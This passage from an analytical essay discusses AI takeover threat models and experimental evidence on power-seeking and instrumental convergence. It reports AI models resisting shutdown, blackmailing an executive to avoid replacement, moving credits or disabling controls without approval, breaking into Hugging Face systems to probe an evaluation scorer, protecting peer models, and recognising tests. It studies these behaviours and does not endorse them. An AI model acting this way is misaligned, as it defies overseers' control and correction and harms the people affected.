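| 25 | 305 | 108 | 26% |
| 50 | 1,032 | 1,174 | 53% |
| 100 | 11,835 | 137,806 | 92% |

If people's and the AI system's resources had grown at the same rate, their shares would have stayed at 90% and 10% for the whole century. Instead, the AI system overtakes people after about 47 years without taking anything from them. People could prevent this by reinvesting as much as it does, but they would have to give up the things they wanted influence for. They may face a similar disadvantage in a war, because a system that doesn't breathe can use weapons that poison the air.

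Dai also doubted that people could copy a superior strategist. An AI system that deferred to its users would have to respect their mistakes, while an unaligned system could exploit them. Some strategies may also be too complicated for people to understand. Christiano replied that users wouldn't have to choose the strategy. They could ask the system to acquire flexible influence for them and make sure they stayed in control of it. The system's judgement of which resources were worth having would reflect everything an unaligned system knew. This reply seems adequate if the system understands what it means for its users to stay in control, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

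In another comment, Dai distinguished keeping a share of influence from getting a good outcome, and suspected that people used the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for both. Gaining influence later can't always make up for what happened in the meantime. For example, people who spent a century keeping pace with AI systems might become able to build any nature reserve they liked, but only after the animals meant for it had died out.

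### Losing a share and being disempowered

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) separates the question of whether AI systems will gain a great deal of power from whether people will lose theirs. He thinks writers on AI takeover have concentrated on the first question and neglected what would have to be true for AI's gain in power to lead to people's loss of it. He also points out that takeover could disempower humanity in different senses.

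The growth example shows why it matters which sense is meant. After 50 years, people have more than 11 times the resources they started with, though their share has fallen from 90% to 47%. If they want hospitals, food and free time, they can achieve far more than before. If they want something that goes to the highest bidder, such as a particular stretch of coast, the AI system can now outbid them. If whoever holds most of the resources makes all the laws, people go from making every law to making none around year 47, even though their share barely changes that year. So people can gain power or lose all of it as their share falls, depending on their goals and on how the society makes decisions.

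People might also keep everything they have, but only as long as an AI system let them. A system strong enough to take their hospitals might leave them alone because it had no use for the buildings. The patients would notice no difference, but nobody could stop the system if its plans changed. Stavrianos's measure takes the other players' strategies as given, so it would not capture this dependence if the system's strategy was to leave people alone. By the same measure, the deferential friends have absolute power over their pizza, though any of them would lose it as soon as the others stopped deferring.

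An AI system with more power than people therefore need not destroy them, or even take anything from them. The researcher Rory Svarc made a related argument in *Defending Alignment* (2025), a reply to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who had set out reasons to expect that AI systems might destroy humanity. The philosophers report that he compared AI systems with states, which often have conflicting goals and seek power but do not inevitably destroy one another. A state may want power only up to a point, and may care at least a little about people in other countries.

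Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this but think the comparison fails if one side is much stronger. Peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which works only if each side can do the other serious damage. They also think that, over the thousands of years they consider, states themselves run a serious risk of causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

War uses up resources that the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. The divisions both would accept depend heavily on the balance of strength. Suppose people and an AI system dispute 100 units, a war would destroy 20 of them, and the system would have a 60% chance of winning the rest. If they fight, the system gets 0.6 × 80 = 48 units on average and people get 0.4 × 80 = 32. Any peaceful division that gives the system between 48 and 68 units is better for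 both.

Now suppose the war would destroy only one unit and the system would win with 99% probability. The system can expect about 98 units from fighting, and people can expect about one. Both sides still have reason to make a deal, but the system would not accept one that left people with more than about two units. If people need five to survive, peace on these terms would be no better for them than defeat. A system that cared a little about people might give them the three more units they need, which would be a very small part of its share.

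Without such concern, an AI system seems to have little reason to stop at making people poor. Cappelen and colleagues make this point in reply to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who had suggested that competition with AI systems might leave people alive but with very low well-being. They ask whether competition for resources that pushed people down to subsistence wouldn't also push them below it. It could stop at subsistence if taking people's last few resources would use up more than the AI systems gained, for example because desperate people would fight to keep them.

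Cappelen and colleagues also argue that bad treatment could make AI systems more dangerous. If people constantly destroyed them, replaced them with newer models and took the products of their work, even a moderate desire for self-preservation or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. In the bargaining example, systems treated this way would have less to lose by fighting.

People might do better with many powerful AI systems than with one. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model in which every system has the same chance of being aligned. If that chance is 50%, people have a 50% chance of surviving with a single system. With many systems that bargain peacefully, the aligned half should secure about half the resources, enough for people to survive. Most people would prefer a guaranteed half of the resources to a 50% chance of getting all of them.

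The paper gives several reasons why this model may be too hopeful. The systems might fight instead of bargaining. It might be easy for a misaligned minority to kill everyone despite the efforts of the rest. Aligned systems might also be less capable because of whatever developers did to align them, in which case their share would shrink as the people's did in the growth example. Another weakness is the model's assumption that half the systems will turn out aligned. If developers train all the systems by the same flawed method, they may all be misaligned, and having many of them would then protect people no better than having one.

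## What experiments show about power-seeking across different goals

Since 2025, researchers have watched language models resist shutdown, break rules to get resources and write blackmail messages. Most of these experiments show that a model may seek power or survival while working on one assigned task. Instrumental convergence is a broader thesis about agents with very different goals, and none of the experiments so far tests it cleanly.

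### What a test of universality requires

To find out whether AI systems follow universal strategies, researchers would have to vary the final goal, keep the environment fixed and see whether the systems use the same strategies. For example, they could put a model in charge of a simulated workshop next to somebody else's generator, and ask it for paperclips in some runs, diamonds in others and a library catalogue in the rest.

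Testing only one goal would not show whether a model seeks power whatever its goal. If a model that makes paperclips takes the generator in 90% of runs, it might do the same for any goal, or it might take it only because bending wire uses a lot of electricity.

Even a model that took the generator for every goal might do it out of habit. The researchers would therefore also need runs in which the generator is useless, perhaps because the workshop already has all the electricity it can use. These invented results show how two models could look the same until the researchers made that comparison:

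| Assigned goal | Model 1, useful generator | Model 1, useless generator | Model 2, useful generator | Model 2, useless generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 90% | 4% | 90% | 88% |
| Diamonds | 87% | 3% | 89% | 90% |
| Library catalogue | 84% | 5% | 91% | 87% |

Model 1 takes the generator because doing so helps it achieve its goal, whereas Model 2 takes it whether or not it helps. Model 2's behaviour therefore isn't evidence of instrumental reasoning, though it may be just as dangerous.

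A prompt that assigns a goal may also leave the model's final goal unchanged. A model that makes paperclips on request may ultimately be trying to follow instructions or earn approval, and it would make diamonds for the same reason. To vary the final goal, researchers would have to train copies of a model towards different goals and check that the training had worked, since the same training can be compatible with several goals. Changing the prompt is much easier, and the experiments below mostly rely on it.

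### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. They tested thirteen models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

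An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. Palisade tried placing the instructions in different parts of the prompt, which may explain why the figures differ.

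Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that unclear instructions explained much of the resistance. The models had instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, but the instructions didn't make clear which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told three models that shutdown took priority and how to comply with it, the resistance disappeared. As Thorstad notes, it also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

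In another condition, the shutdown message arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This is what we would expect if a model resisted shutdown only to finish the maths. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had just as much reason to resist afterwards.

This control suggests that instrumental reasoning and unclear instructions can both help explain the shutdown avoidance. The original instructions gave the models a task that shutdown would interrupt, and some avoided shutdown to complete it. Clearer instructions changed which aim took priority.

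Thorstad objects that this was a single task in which resisting did no significant harm. He adds that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading fits the runs with explicit instructions better than the runs without them, in which o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most of the time. The models always had the same maths task, so even a 100% resistance rate would not have shown that they would resist when pursuing other goals. Researchers could extend the test by replacing the maths with translation or filing, and including a task that shutdown would help to complete.

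### Blackmail without a conflict of goals

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models a stronger reason to avoid being switched off. In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar acts when these were the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

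In the scenario, the model faced both the threat of replacement and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans. In another version, Lynch and colleagues removed the assigned goal and told the model that its replacement would share its goals. Most models still used blackmail.

A model reasoning instrumentally about a shared goal should step aside for a more competent successor, like the benefactor described earlier, unless it doubts that the goals really are the same. The observed behaviour was the opposite, so it isn't clear evidence of universality, even though it appeared both with and without the assigned goal.

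Some models expressed this doubt in their written reasoning. Others reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes. The version without a goal conflict is therefore better evidence that models can value their own survival, or act as though they do, than that survival is useful for many goals.

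*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes a replication with seven smaller models. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs, Ministral 8B in 18% and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in 3%, while three models never did. Adding three lines of instructions that encouraged the models to use all available information, including personal information, raised Ministral's rate to 68% and Gemma's to 61%. In later runs, the threat of replacement alone produced blackmail in at most 1% of runs with small models, but in 24% with the larger DeepSeek Chat.

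### A benchmark with many goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) covers a wider range of goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The goals given to the model include making a climate conference succeed, improving access to education, and keeping a small team productive. The model describes what it would do, and another model judges whether the answer contains the behaviour being tested.

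However, each goal comes with its own situation. If a model proposes deception for the conference but not for the education project, the reason could be the goal or the conference's troublesome guests. The conference prompt also includes a request for any steps that people might not immediately notice, so a model that lists covert steps may only be following instructions.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much instructions affect the results by adding a short text to the end of each prompt. One version encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act and finish the job, and the other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. The table gives, for several versions of Qwen3, the share of usable answers that contained an instrumental strategy. Base models have only learned to continue text. The other two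 kinds had further training, one to follow instructions and the other to reason at length.

| Qwen3 version | Text encourages the behaviour | Text forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

A change of nearly 79 percentage points for the 30B Instruct model is strong evidence that instructions can determine what a model proposes on this benchmark. It doesn't show what the models would have proposed without either instruction. The base models can describe instrumental strategies without any training that rewards them for achieving goals, presumably by imitating the many things people have written about scheming machines and people.

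He et al. wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes such strategies more likely. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined this by applying the same benchmark to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

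The rate was 25.0% after the first stage and 38.2% after the second. It reached 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% after the first stage to 22.4% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues point out that solving a maths or coding problem correctly gives a model little direct incentive to gather resources or protect itself. If so, reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as running a business, might have a different effect.

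The decline depends heavily on one judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers. The two judges agreed on 75% of answers at the first stage and 88% at the last, exactly the shares that GPT-4o had classed as harmless. The average difference between their scores also equalled GPT-4o's own average score. Both results would follow if Gemini had scored every answer zero, in which case it found no decline because its scores started at zero.

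The researchers also limited every response to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words). If later training made the model reason for longer, this limit may have cut off more of its responses before they reached a plan. Even a real decline in what the model wrote would not show that it had lost the underlying tendency.

### When the shortcut stops being useful

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) describe the experiment closest to the comparison between a useful and a useless generator. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a model has to keep a cloud service with too small a budget from slowing down. The model can reduce the service's costs and request more money, or it can move credits from another team without approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to override maintenance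 controls or disable a shutdown.

Each task had eight variants, and each model attempted every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table shows six of the variants, with 210 runs in each.

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden but useful, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
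| Useful, with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, with the official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

In the most informative comparison, both variants permitted the shortcut, but the models took it 8.1% of the time when it was useful and only 0.5% when it was not. Instrumental reasoning would explain this difference, but a habit of taking shortcuts would not. Telling the models that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut, but blocking the official route made them take it far more often.

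The models also tended to try the official route before taking a shortcut. A review of the transcripts confirmed that the shortcut served the assigned task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of these the model had already tried the official route. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have had less reason to try the official route first. When the models could not complete the budget task through the official route, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

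In a small follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The effect of the reporting option suggests that some rule-breaking comes from having no acceptable way to stop.

The experiment still doesn't establish universality, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge. Each task has its own shortcut, so the goal and the means change together. Three tasks account for 85% of the cases, and the two Gemini models account for 66%. To test convergence, researchers could offer the same resource, such as the spare credits, to models with many different tasks.

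Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, came closer to keeping the environment fixed. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them maintenance, configuration and security jobs. Some runs included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and some included a warning that reviewers would look for cheating. Language models judged whether the agent had gained access or resources that the job didn't require, hidden its actions or resisted termination. After correcting for the judges' errors, the researchers estimated power-seeking rates of 0% to about 5% per model across 2,800 tasks. When the researchers explicitly prompted a model to seek power, the judges detected it every time.

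These low rates are reassuring about ordinary computer maintenance, but they are weaker evidence against instrumental convergence because extra power would have been of little use in some of the tasks. In one example, the model has to create an account that can only read certain files. Giving itself unrestricted access would not improve that account, so even a model that seeks power whenever it is useful would have no reason to do so. Azarm and colleagues found other failures to be more pronounced, including satisfying a test without doing the intended work and resisting changes to a goal.

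### Whether the rates have fallen

Blackmail has become much rarer in some developers' models, but not in all of them. Researchers who repeated Anthropic's scenario in 2026 found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never blackmailed the executive, compared with a rate of 96% for Opus 4 in the original experiment. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 91% for GPT-4.1 to 1% for GPT-5.4 and 0% for GPT-5.5. But DeepSeek V3.2 still blackmailed the executive in 94% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95%.

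The 5% rates in the office and Linux experiments aren't comparable with these figures, because those experiments involve different acts, milder pressure and more alternatives. The same model could score 95% in one setting and 5% in another. The InstrumentalEval results don't establish a trend either, because the researchers used different models, judges and prompts.

Newer models may also have become better at recognising tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time in the repeated blackmail scenario, and in an example the researchers published, it identified the situation as a test. It might behave worse in a situation it believed was real. The office experiment gives some evidence that test recognition doesn't explain other models' good behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, and reviewers found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 of all 1,680 transcripts.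 But if the runs were independent, zero cases in 168 would be compatible with a true shortcut rate of nearly 2%.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. In its follow-up work on simulated deployments, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention being evaluated, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

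### Agents that wanted to understand their scorer

Serious incidents have occurred despite low rates in tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, adds that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining shared infrastructure and credentials.

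Understanding the scorer could help with every task it would grade, so the strategy is close to universal among the goals of passing those tasks. It is goal-specific if the set of goals also includes making paperclips, making diamonds and helping people flourish, because none of those depends on a score in that evaluation.

How general a strategy seems also depends on how broadly it is described. Learning how the scorer works is one way of gathering information about whatever determines success, which nearly any agent has reason to do. Knowledge of one scorer serves fewer goals than credentials or computing infrastructure can, but more than the solution to a single task. The agents' reasons therefore ranged from fairly general to very specific, with the most common somewhere in between.

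The incident does not test whether the strategy is universal, because it included no agents with unrelated goals for comparison. The agents' interest in the scorer may have come from instrumental reasoning about their task, or from training that had rewarded high scores so often that they sought them wherever they could. Researchers could test these explanations by giving similar agents tasks with no scorer, or with a scorer whose verdict had no consequences, and checking whether they still looked for ways to influence scoring.

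### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Five explanations have come up repeatedly, and each predicts that a different change should affect the behaviour.

| Explanation | Change that should make a large difference |
|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Making the power useless for the goal |
| Instruction-following | Stating clearly which instruction comes first |
| Imitation of human text | Removing the dramatic details but keeping the incentives |
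| Habits rewarded in training | Rewarding different behaviour during training |
| Awareness of being tested | Removing signs of a test |

The evidence for instrumental reasoning is strongest in the office experiment, where usefulness mattered even though permission stayed the same, and in DeepMind's version of the maths test, where resistance stopped when the task ended. In both cases, the reasoning seems to have served the current task. It may be possible to control a model that reasons this way only about its current task with clear instructions. But if the model found power useful for nearly every task, it could still seek power in nearly every deployment, even without a lasting goal of its own.

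Instruction-following clearly affects the results on InstrumentalEval and in Palisade's experiment. It explains less of Anthropic's blackmail results, because nobody asked the models to blackmail anyone, and even less of the results when the models had no assigned goal. Clear instructions can also hide instrumental reasoning. A model might reason that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but give priority to the instruction. It would then try to avoid shutdown if the instruction were removed.

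Imitation is a plausible explanation for the blackmail. A hidden affair, a deadline and a threatened machine are familiar ingredients of fiction, and a model that has learned to continue stories might write the expected next scene. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes findings that models also protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. Imitation could explain this too, since such loyalty is common in human writing and protecting another model usually does little for an assigned task. Researchers could test the explanation by rewriting the blackmail scenario as a dull dispute over software licences, with the same chance of replacement and equally useful leverage. If blackmail nearly disappeared, imitation would become the better explanation.

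Habits are harder to isolate because training can also teach a model to reason instrumentally. Alparslan and colleagues' results suggest that the stage of training matters, but their study followed a single training process, so it could not compare different rewards. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and reward only one of them for gathering extra resources. If that copy later gathered resources even where they were useless, it would have acquired a habit.

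A model that recognizes a test might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it treats the danger as part of a puzzle. DeepMind's researchers found signs of the second effect in the original maths test. In a third of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Researchers would therefore need to use scenarios that resemble ordinary work and to check whether adding obvious signs of a test changed the results.

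One experiment could test several of these explanations together. Researchers could train ten copies of a model towards ten different final goals and place them all in the same simulated workshop. The generator would be useful in half the runs and useless in the rest, and within each group, half the runs would have a dramatic story and half a plain one. Running each of the 40 combinations 100 times would take 4,000 runs, not many more than the 2,800 tasks in *SysAdmin*. It would be harder to train the ten copies and confirm that their final goals differed. For example, researchers would need to check that the diamond maker still tried to make diamonds when nobody had asked for any.
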